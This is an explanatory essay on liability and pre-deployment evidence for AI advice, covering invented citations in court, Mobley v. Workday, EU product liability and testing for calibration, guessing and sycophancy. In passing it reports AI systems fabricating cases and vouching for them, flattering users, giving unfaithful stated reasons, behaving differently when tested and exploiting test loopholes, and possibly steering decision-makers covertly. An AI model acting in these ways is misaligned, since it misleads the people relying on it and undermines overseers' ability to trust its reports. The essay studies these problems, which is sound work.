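Lawyers have a clearer duty to check what an AI gives them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, lawyers for an injured passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper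 in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers remained responsible for what they filed.

In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, the High Court in London held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and that the same duty applies when they rely on someone else's research. The court was considering two cases together. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man against a London council had cited five non-existent cases. In the other, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The client had done that research himself, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to prevent such filings.

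People have continued to file AI-invented material in court despite the warnings. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about such filings. It had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025, most of them from that year. Many involve people representing themselves, who do not have a lawyer's professional duties. The database cannot include inventions that no judge or opponent noticed.

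A strict duty to verify is fair to lawyers because they can carry it out. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether a case exists, though checking that it supports the argument takes longer. A caseworker can't look up whether a claimant who scores 0.82 is honest. If a court held her to a lawyer's standard of verification, she would have to investigate each claim herself, which she cannot do in the eight minutes the agency gives her.

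### The deployer

Employees rarely pay compensation themselves. If a hospital's radiologist negligently follows wrong advice, the hospital is normally vicariously liable. A benefits agency may also be vicariously liable for its caseworker, but courts in some countries are reluctant to let people sue public bodies for negligence over benefit decisions. The claimant may then have to rely on an appeal, which can restore his payments but may not compensate him for losing his flat.

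An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee did something wrong. Suppose the file contained proof that the claimant was honest, but no caseworker could have found it in eight minutes. The caseworker who handled it may not have been negligent, and then the agency would not be vicariously liable. The claimant would have to argue that the agency was itself negligent in setting the time limit, buying an untested model or failing to train its staff. This is harder to prove, because he knows what happened to his claim but not how the agency chose its software. An agency that gives its caseworkers too little time for careful review may therefore weaken the simplest claim against it.

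Deployers have also tried to treat the software as a separate party. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline liable. No employee had checked the chatbot's answer, so the airline could not plausibly pass responsibility to anyone else.

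Montgomery points out that employers are liable for discriminatory hiring results even if another company supplied the screening tool. But rejected applicants often don't know which tool an employer used, and one who applies to 100 companies would have to bring 100 lawsuits. Suing the vendor that supplied all 100 companies would be simpler, if the law allows it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software. He says they all rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. Another job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already a contractor in a role that he says required the same qualifications. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers.

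Workday's main defence is that employers make the hiring decisions. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The company also says its tools evaluate only job qualifications and that it tests them rigorously for bias.

The federal laws against employment discrimination apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a vendor can be such an agent if employers hand over to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She wrote that software from the vendor, Workday, was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She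 was describing the allegations of the plaintiff, Mobley, which a judge must assume to be true when ruling on a motion to dismiss, though people sometimes quote her words as a finding about the software.

Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. The vendor's managers in the benefits case are in a similar position to the hypothetical vendor, because they hid the model's fault from the agency.

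She said, however, that a vendor would not be an employer's agent if the employer used its software only to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the older ones, just as the maker of a spreadsheet would not be.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but let the claims of *disparate impact* continue. These claims concern practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

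### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age discrimination claim. Those eligible are applicants aged 40 or over who have used Workday's platform since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday said that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in that period, but the group is smaller than that because many of the applications came from the same people or from people under 40.

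Workday argued that the group had no members, because its software does not recommend anyone. The judge pointed to a tool that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a recruiter made the final decision, so the case concerns AI advice as well as automatic rejection.

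Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow or end the case:

- In March 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. She later refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).
- On 22 June 2026, she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, even for applicants and jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law an agent is liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable too.

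Workday won part of the June ruling. The judge dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a claim about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add either claim.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent a much larger class of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this in November and also asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. The company argues that the plaintiffs have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers, most of whom, it says, have never used the skills-matching tool. Judge Lin is due to hear arguments about the class in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether any of Workday's tools discriminate.

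### Is the vendor an agent?

Judge Lin's theory faced a new challenge after the US Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Courts no longer have to defer to a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In January 2025, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that vendor liability survives because it never depended on that guidance. The argument has four steps:

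1. The main employment discrimination law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, covers "any agent" of an employer but does not define "agent".
2. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that undefined terms of this kind normally have the meaning judges have developed in the common law.
3. In the common law, an agent agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control.
4. Workday screens applicants on behalf of employers, who keep the right to control it. They can switch features off, check the results, overrule a rating or end the contract.

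The fourth step is the most open to challenge. An employer can't see how the software produces its ratings or decide how it assesses a particular applicant, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor that sells a finished service. Chang replies that agency requires only a right of control, even one the employer seldom uses, and that an agent may exercise professional judgement the employer cannot direct. A lawyer, for example, is the client's agent even though the client does not dictate the legal analysis.

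This reply may apply too broadly. Customers can also switch off, overrule or cancel an ordinary database, and Chang does not think a database vendor is an agent. Chang distinguishes the two kinds of vendor by *decisional weight*, or how far the vendor's output determines which applicants advance. By this test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any recruiter sees them, or if the software only recommends but recruiters almost always follow it. In the second case, a recruiter's final say would not protect the vendor, since a biased recommendation can cause a rejection even when a person approves it.

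The test resembles the one in the SCHUFA judgment, where the court treated a score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. It makes sense for a single applicant, but the same product could make Workday the agent of one company and not of another, depending on how each company's recruiters use it. This helps Workday argue against a class action. In 2025, Judge Lin thought the central question was whether the ratings put people over 40 at a disadvantage, and that the answer did not depend on how much weight each employer gave them. If that weight determines whether Workday is an agent at all, she may also need evidence about what individual employers did.

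Workday also relies on *Miller v. Maxwell's*, a 1993 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these laws. The court wanted to protect people with limited resources, and thought that an employer facing liability would keep its own staff from breaking the law. Judge Lin and Chang both point out that neither reason applies to a large software company that its customers do not closely control.

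The practical objection is that vendors could not afford to be sued over hiring by thousands of customers. Chang answers that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced such liability for decades without collapsing. But a staffing agency usually handles far fewer applicants than Workday, so one mistake does not affect millions of people at once. Workday's scale makes the potential damages much larger, and also makes it more valuable for the vendor to find the mistake.

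Chang adds that a federal judge, California's regulator and Mobley's lawyers all reached the same view independently. This is weak evidence, because the regulator finished its rules and the lawyers filed their current complaint after Judge Lin's 2024 order. The California rules matter more as law. Since October 2025, their definition of an agent has included anyone who performs a function employers traditionally perform, whether or not they use an automated decision system, so a vendor sued under the rules has less room to argue about the common law.

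Not every developer is an agent of the employer that uses its model. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, and an employer builds its own screening tool with it, the company has not agreed to act on the employer's behalf. Chang concludes that only the employer is liable in that case.

### Developers and defective products

In the European Union, a developer can be liable for its software as a product. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that did not settle whether software was a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a model into another firm's product can be liable as the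 maker of a defective component.

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeable use could matter for AI advice, because developers can foresee that busy doctors will sometimes follow a wrong recommendation. The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a doctor should have caught the mistake, but it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor's hospital afterwards.

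Proving a defect in a complex model could cost more than the claim is worth, so the directive makes proof easier. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption. Claimants cannot yet use a breach of the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to trigger a presumption, because the EU postponed those duties until December 2027.

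A single wrong output does not show that a system is defective. Suppose a scan-reading system misses 5% of bleeds, the developer says so clearly, and no available system does better. A patient whose bleed is missed may have no claim, because nobody was entitled to expect a system that never misses. She would have a better case if the system missed 30% of bleeds in people with earlier brain surgery and the developer had tested it only on patients without such surgery.

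Wrong advice may also not count as a product defect. In 2021 the CJEU ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The new directive likewise excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer could argue that a chatbot's treatment advice is more like the column than a faulty pacemaker. That argument seems weaker for medical software, because its purpose is to give advice, but courts have not yet decided the question.

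The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data, but not financial loss or discrimination on their own. A patient injured by a diagnostic system may be able to sue its developer, but the benefits claimant cannot use the directive to recover his lost rent money. A European applicant in Mobley's position could not use it to claim for discrimination either.

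In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system caused harm, including harm outside product liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims outside product liability still depend on each country's own rules on negligence and discrimination.

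Member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. A hospital's older system normally stays under the 1985 rules unless someone has since modified it substantially.

### What each rule encourages

Liability also gives people a reason to prevent harm, and the three rules give that reason to different parties. Suppose a scan-reading system misses bleeds in patients who have had brain surgery, causing £500,000 of harm a year at one hospital. Two precautions would be worth their cost. The developer could prevent £300,000 of that harm by spending £100,000 to retrain the system, and the hospital could prevent another £100,000 by spending £50,000 on second readings.

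If courts had all these figures, fault liability would encourage the developer to retrain the system and the hospital to do second readings. A court would probably call it negligent to save £100,000 by allowing £300,000 in harm to patients. But a patient may never learn that the developer could have retrained the system, and a developer that expects this has less reason to retrain it. Strict liability restores that reason, because the developer pays for the harm whether or not anyone can show what it should have done. But if only the developer paid, the hospital would save £50,000 by skipping the second readings.

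| Rule | Decider | Deployer | Vendor or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Has reason to check advice as a careful professional would | Has reason to take precautions a court is likely to notice | Has reason to take precautions a court is likely to notice |
| Vicarious | Is under pressure mainly from the employer | Has reason to train and supervise staff | Has no added reason for care |
| Strict, for defective products | Has no added reason for care | Has no added reason for care | Has reason to prevent defects, even ones that are hard to prove were careless |

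Strict liability for the developer and fault liability for the hospital would together encourage both to take precautions, and EU patients will have roughly this combination. It gives less incentive to the individuals who make the decisions, because their employers usually pay the damages. Regulators can fill that gap by disciplining individuals, as they do with lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings.

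All three rules share a weakness because people sue over some harms much more than others. A patient with a missed bleed may claim hundreds of thousands of pounds, while one who has an unnecessary scan after a false alarm usually claims nothing. A developer that pays only for missed bleeds can reduce its costs by making the system flag more scans. This may be worse for patients overall, and it gives radiologists more false alarms to dismiss.

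### What contracts can shift

Vendors and deployers can agree on who will bear the cost of a claim, for example through an *indemnity*, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers to review their contracts for indemnities, vendors' statements about bias testing, and the right to audit the software. An injured person, such as a job applicant, can still sue a company that has an indemnity, and the Product Liability Directive forbids developers to exclude their liability to injured people by contract. A company's promises to its own customers can also create liability. The surviving claims over nH Predict rest on UnitedHealth's written promise about who would make coverage decisions.

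An indemnity is worth only what the party giving it must pay and is able to pay. If a vendor caps its indemnity at one year's fees of £200,000, and an employer loses a £1 million discrimination case, the employer still pays £800,000. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the employer may have to pay the full £1 million.

Indemnities can also undo the incentives that liability creates. If the hospital agreed to cover everything the developer might owe patients, the developer would no longer save £300,000 by retraining its system. The hospital would then have the strongest reason to want the system retrained, but it could not do the work itself. Before signing, it would need to negotiate the right to test the system and to require the developer to fix any faults it found.

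## What must be known about the AI before people rely on its advice?

A hospital that negotiates the right to test an AI system still has to decide what to test for. If the system acted alone, the hospital could count its errors and weigh them by the harm they do. When the system only advises, a doctor may catch an error before it reaches the patient, so the harm also depends on which errors the doctor can detect.

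Suppose a benefits agency is choosing between two fraud-detection models. The first gives wrong advice on 10% of claims, but most of its mistakes are obvious, such as a high score caused by a mistyped date of birth. The second is wrong on only 5%, but its mistakes look just like correct advice. If caseworkers catch 80% of the first model's mistakes and 20% of the second's, and always accept correct advice, 2% of decisions will be wrong with the first model and 4% with the second. The first model is therefore the better adviser, even though the second would make fewer mistakes without caseworkers.

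Only a trial with caseworkers can measure how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Tests of the model alone can show whether its output gives caseworkers useful information for catching them, for example whether a high score means a high probability, or whether the model indicates when it lacks the information to answer.

### Accuracy on the deployer's own cases

A vendor's accuracy figure describes the cases the vendor tested. The agency needs a figure for its own claims, which it can get by running the model on closed claims that the developer did not use for training. It also has to know which of those claims were fraudulent. If it investigated only claims with high scores, it would never find the frauds the model missed, so it should investigate a random sample that includes claims with low scores.

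A model can also be wrong much more often for one group than its average error rate suggests. Suppose the agency tests 1,000 claims and the model is wrong on 80 of them, or 8%. Only 50 of the claims come from people who move often, and the model is wrong on 15 of those, or 30%. With so few claims, the true error rate for this group could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. To narrow that range to 26% to 34%, the agency would need about 500 claims from people who move often, so it has to seek them out.

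Accuracy is harder to measure when several answers could be acceptable. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system they had developed to help physicians plan treatment. Twenty senior physicians wrote six requirements for each of 40 hospital cases without seeing the system's answers. Other physicians then wrote plans for these cases. Their plans averaged about 53 out of 100 without help, 61 when they could search the system's reference material and 66 when they used the system.

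The 40 cases were unpublished, which matters because a model may have seen published cases in training. However, the researchers picked difficult cases, so the scores do not show how well the system would do with a hospital's ordinary patients. The scores also measure only the physicians' written plans, which nobody used to treat patients.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, 82% of the claims it scores at 0.82 should be fraudulent. To check this, a tester groups claims with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share that proved fraudulent.

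Suppose the agency investigates 500 claims that scored about 0.82 and finds fraud in 300, or 60%. The table shows how this affects the agency's policy if the agency still considers a wrongful suspension three times as bad as a missed fraud.

| For every 100 claims that score 0.82 | If 82 are fraudulent | If 60 are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 18 | 40 |
| Harm from suspending all 100 | 54 | 120 |
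| Harm from continuing all 100 | 82 | 60 |

Suspending everyone does less harm than continuing everyone if the score is accurate, but twice as much harm if only 60% of these claims are fraudulent. A caseworker is unlikely to notice from her own cases that the score is inaccurate, because most of the people she suspends are guilty either way and she may never hear about the ones who are innocent.

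The agency can correct the problem by displaying 0.60 whenever the model produces 0.82. Because 0.60 is below the agency's threshold of 0.75, the prompt to suspend would no longer appear. The correction leaves the ranking of claimants unchanged, so it does not improve how well the model distinguishes honest claimants from dishonest ones.

A model can be calibrated overall and still mislead caseworkers about a particular group. For example, a tenth of the claims scoring 0.82 might come from people who move often. If 60% of those claims and about 84% of the rest are fraudulent, the overall rate is still 82%. Calibration is also no use without accuracy. If 5% of all claims are fraudulent, a model that gives every claim a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the caseworker distinguish fraudulent claims from legitimate ones.

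The confidence level a language model states with an answer may be unreliable. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) put very hard academic questions to the leading models of the time and asked how confident they were. The models got most of the questions wrong, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. The test included only questions that leading models had failed, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary questions, and models have improved greatly since then. But an institution that shows decision-makers a model's stated confidence should still check it the same way it would check a fraud score.

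### Guessing

An adviser that doesn't know the answer can decline to give one, so whoever is making the decision knows to look elsewhere. If it guesses instead, the guess may look the same as an answer it knows.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions they cannot answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are all leading models, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how often it will guess.

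The rate at which a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer does not show how often its answers are wrong, because that also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose one model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the other 20. It gives about 92 answers, of which 12 are wrong, or 13%. Another model knows only 40 and guesses on 11% of the other 60. It gives about 47 answers, of which 7 are wrong, or 14%. A person using the advice has slightly more reason to trust an answer from the first model, even though it guesses at a much higher rate. A buyer should therefore ask for both the guessing rate and the share of questions the model knows the answers to, preferably measured on questions like those its own staff will ask.

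### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Testers measure it by submitting the same case with no user opinion, a correct one and an incorrect one, and counting how often the answer changes. The change after an incorrect opinion matters most because it shows how often the model would confirm a user's mistake.

Sycophancy is mainly a problem for advisers, since a system that acts alone may have no user to agree with. It makes the AI's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. If a caseworker is right about 75% of claims, and a model whose errors are independent of hers is right about 85%, they will be right about 94% of the claims on which they agree. If the model only repeats her opinion, they will agree on every claim and be right about 75%, though agreement on any one claim would look the same to her.

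In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses often repeated the physician's own. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) describes research that traces sycophancy partly to training. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their expectations.

### Stability under rewording

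Two caseworkers may describe the same claim to an AI in different words. If they get different advice, the claimant's payments depend on which caseworker handled the claim. Testers can check for this by rewording each case without changing the facts and counting how often the advice changes.

Testing whether an AI's advice changes when a question is reworded takes little effort because nobody needs to know the right answers. If two wordings of a yes-or-no question produce different answers, one answer must be wrong. So if the advice changes on 10% of questions, the model's average error rate across the two wordings is at least 5%. The test cannot find mistakes that the model makes under both wordings.

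Okumura found that the purpose of a question can greatly affect whether a model draws a causal conclusion. He gave four models statistics about companies' use of AI that showed a correlation but too little evidence to infer causation. When he asked for an academic assessment, the models withheld a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials. When he presented the same statistics as a practical business question, they withheld one in only 7% to 18%. When the practical question asked for a recommendation or a rationale, only one response in 200 withheld a causal conclusion.

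The models could still identify the problem when prompted. When Okumura asked them to reconsider their judgement in terms of causal relationships, 71% to 100% of the incautious responses became cautious. But a busy manager would have to know to ask. The experiment used only six scenarios, all about companies adopting AI, so the figures may not apply to other subjects. The result is still a warning for the benefits agency. A caseworker who asks an AI to explain why a claim is suspicious may get a fluent account of the three changes of address that doesn't mention that honest people also move.

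### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A reason that a caseworker can check helps her detect a mistake if the reason is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the output. Suppose the screen gives "three changes of address" as the reason for a high score that depended on the claimant's nationality. She could find an innocent explanation for every move and still not have examined what produced the score.

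One way to test this is to change the stated reason and see whether the output changes. If the agency deletes the three moves from the record and the score stays at 0.82, the score did not depend on them. Another way is to plant an influence and see whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so a buyer should ask for results on the model it intends to use.

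Unfaithful reasons matter less when the person making the decision can check the whole argument herself. A lawyer who reads a cited case and finds that it supports her point can use it, regardless of how the AI came to suggest it. Unfaithful reasons matter most when they only make a conclusion plausible, as in the benefits case, or when the real reason might be unlawful.

An AI adviser might also steer deciders covertly, for instance by leaving out facts that point the other way, and developers test for this.

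### Shared errors

A model's mistakes can do more damage when many institutions use it. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the ten tools err independently, the chance that all of them reject her is about one in ten million. If the employers all use the same tool and it rates her the same way each time, the chance is 20%, even though qualified applicants receive an average of two wrongful rejections in both cases.

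Buying from different vendors may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. An institution that uses one model to check another's advice therefore gets less protection than it might expect.

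No employer or agency can measure from its own records how often different vendors' systems make errors about the same people. A regulator could measure this by asking vendors to run their systems on a common set of cases and then comparing the errors.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

All these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in tests, more often than they did a year earlier. A model could therefore be less careful with a real claim than it was in an evaluation.

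This can happen without any attempt to deceive. An academic question looks more like a test than a request for business advice does, so a developer who measured caution only with academic questions would have given Okumura's four models excellent marks, while the models' users would have seen quite different behavior.

A simple fraud model that uses 20 columns of data cannot detect that it is being tested, but its test results can still go out of date. Honest people may move more often because rents rise, or staff may start to record addresses differently. The vendor may also update the model or change a setting. Artificial Analysis measured guessing at particular effort settings, so a hospital that chose a cheaper setting could not assume the same rates of guessing.

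The agency can narrow the gap with a silent trial. It runs the model on incoming claims for some weeks without showing anyone the output, then compares the scores with what investigators find. To test a language model, it should use questions its staff have actually typed, including hurried ones. It should repeat the tests after every update.

### What existing standards demand

Four standards from medicine, banking and the courts show how differently institutions approach this evidence.

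| Standard | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | A full report of an early trial with real users | In use, but sets no pass mark |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Enough information for clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation | Final since January 2026, but not binding |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Validation, and challenge by independent experts | Revised in April 2026, but not enforceable |
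| Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Proof that AI output is reliable when a party offers it at trial without an expert | Not adopted, and under study |

The DECIDE-AI checklist covers the stage between testing a medical system on old records and running a large trial. The IDEAL Collaboration, a research group that develops methods for evaluating new treatments, lists the checklist's four concerns: how the system performs when first used in a real clinic, how safe it is, how well it suits its users, and how to prepare for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reports that the checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. For example, researchers must describe the intended users and how the system will fit into patients' care.

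Of the four standards, DECIDE-AI focuses most on the people who receive the advice. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of cancer research, argues that researchers should document how clinicians review, override or act on recommendations without waiting until they have established the model's accuracy. But DECIDE-AI only specifies what researchers should report, so a study could follow every item and still show that the system is dangerous.

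The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows companies to sell some decision-support software without regulating it as a device. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software must let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. The company should explain the method in plain language, describe the data so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their patients, and report results that show which groups the software is untested or unreliable for. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient.

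Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions also does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases in such situations. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same software predicted problems in the next 24 hours. Software that analyses medical images remains a device regardless of urgency.

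This is close to the principle that an adviser's errors matter less if the decider can detect them. The test is weak because it concerns what the software is intended to enable. The FDA says developers may need to test usability in some cases, but it does not generally ask for evidence that clinicians do review the basis for the software's advice or catch its mistakes. A doctor with 30 patients waiting may have no more time to do this than one in an emergency.

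Banks have long relied on models that their users did not build. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three US regulators replaced guidance from 2011 but kept its central idea, *effective challenge*. This means critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing in the bank to get them corrected. A caseworker who doubts a score may have no such expertise, independence, or standing, so her agency would need someone else to challenge the model before she used it.

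Under the guidance, banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret, and consider whether several models within the bank share the same data or assumptions. The guidance doesn't address many banks making the same mistake. The Federal Reserve says banks will face no supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow the guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI, the kind most likely to guess or to flatter a user. The OCC (2026), another of the three regulators, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI.

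The proposed Rule 707 would close a loophole in American trials. An expert witness who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable, but a party can try to avoid this requirement by presenting the output without an expert. No current evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin that Solum (2026) quotes in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*.

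The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the proposal in May. Under the new draft, a party offering an AI system's output as evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. According to an accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represents the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. If nobody can explain how the system works, the judge should usually exclude the output unless an expert can show by other means, such as validation studies, that the system has a low error rate.

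These are the most demanding requirements of the four, but they may never take effect. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections that the original draft could cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage, and that expensive experts would disadvantage poorer parties. Instead of publishing the redraft, the committee sent it to outside specialists. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled at their 15 October meeting to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Officials are moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that, as of May, any version was more than three years from taking effect.

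The rule would also not cover many court decisions that use AI advice, because the federal evidence rules mostly do not apply to bail and sentencing, where judges see risk scores. A jury could therefore get better evidence about an AI's reliability than a judge deciding whether to send someone to prison.

### How much evidence to demand

No institution can test everything before every use of AI, so the evidence it requires should increase with how much harm a mistake would do and how hard the mistake would be to reverse or notice in time. A tool that recommends chemotherapy needs more scrutiny than one that drafts appointment letters.

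The benefits case shows why reversibility matters. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims a year that score 0.82, and caseworkers catch a tenth of the wrongful suspensions. If 18% of the claimants are honest, 1,620 people wrongly lose their payments, compared with 3,600 if 40% are honest. An agency that has not checked its model's calibration could therefore be wronging 1,980 more people a year than it thinks. Those additional people would go a total of 5,940 days without money if payments were restored after three days, or 178,200 days if it took 90. Because the harm is 30 times greater with the longer delay, the agency then has a much stronger duty to test the score. It could also reduce the risk by asking for documents before it stops any payments.

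How hard an AI's output is to check should be a separate factor in deciding how much testing it needs before people rely on it. The developer of a legal research tool should measure how often it invents cases, but a lawyer who looks up the cases protects the client even if that figure is wrong. A caseworker has no similar way to check a fraud score, so the claimant depends much more on tests done in advance.

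| Evidence | When to demand it | Who should produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on local cases and subgroups | Whenever advice affects decisions about people | The deployer, with outcomes it has checked |
| Calibration | Whenever a score reaches a decider or triggers a prompt | The deployer, with corrections from the vendor |
| Rate of guessing | When the AI answers factual questions | The developer, with checks by an outside tester |
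| Sycophancy and stability | When users describe cases in their own words | The developer in general, and the deployer for its own staff's questions |
| Faithfulness of reasons | When deciders depend on reasons they cannot fully check | The developer, with access for outside evaluators |
| Shared errors | When many institutions use the same or similar models | A regulator, with data from vendors |
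| A trial with deciders | When mistakes are serious and hard to notice or reverse | The deployer, with an independent evaluator |

The developer should produce the evidence that requires access to the model, and the deployer should produce the evidence that requires access to its cases and staff. Neither should be the only judge of the results, because the developer wants to sell the system, and an official at the deployer who has already announced savings from it wants it to pass. For serious decisions, the deployer should set the acceptable error rates before testing begins and give someone outside the project the power to stop it.

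A small charity or a rural clinic may not be able to afford to test an AI product itself. If each one had to, only large institutions could use AI advice, and patients with no specialist nearby might lose most. Regulators or professional bodies could test common products once and publish the results by subgroup, so that each clinic would only need to check a smaller sample of its own cases.

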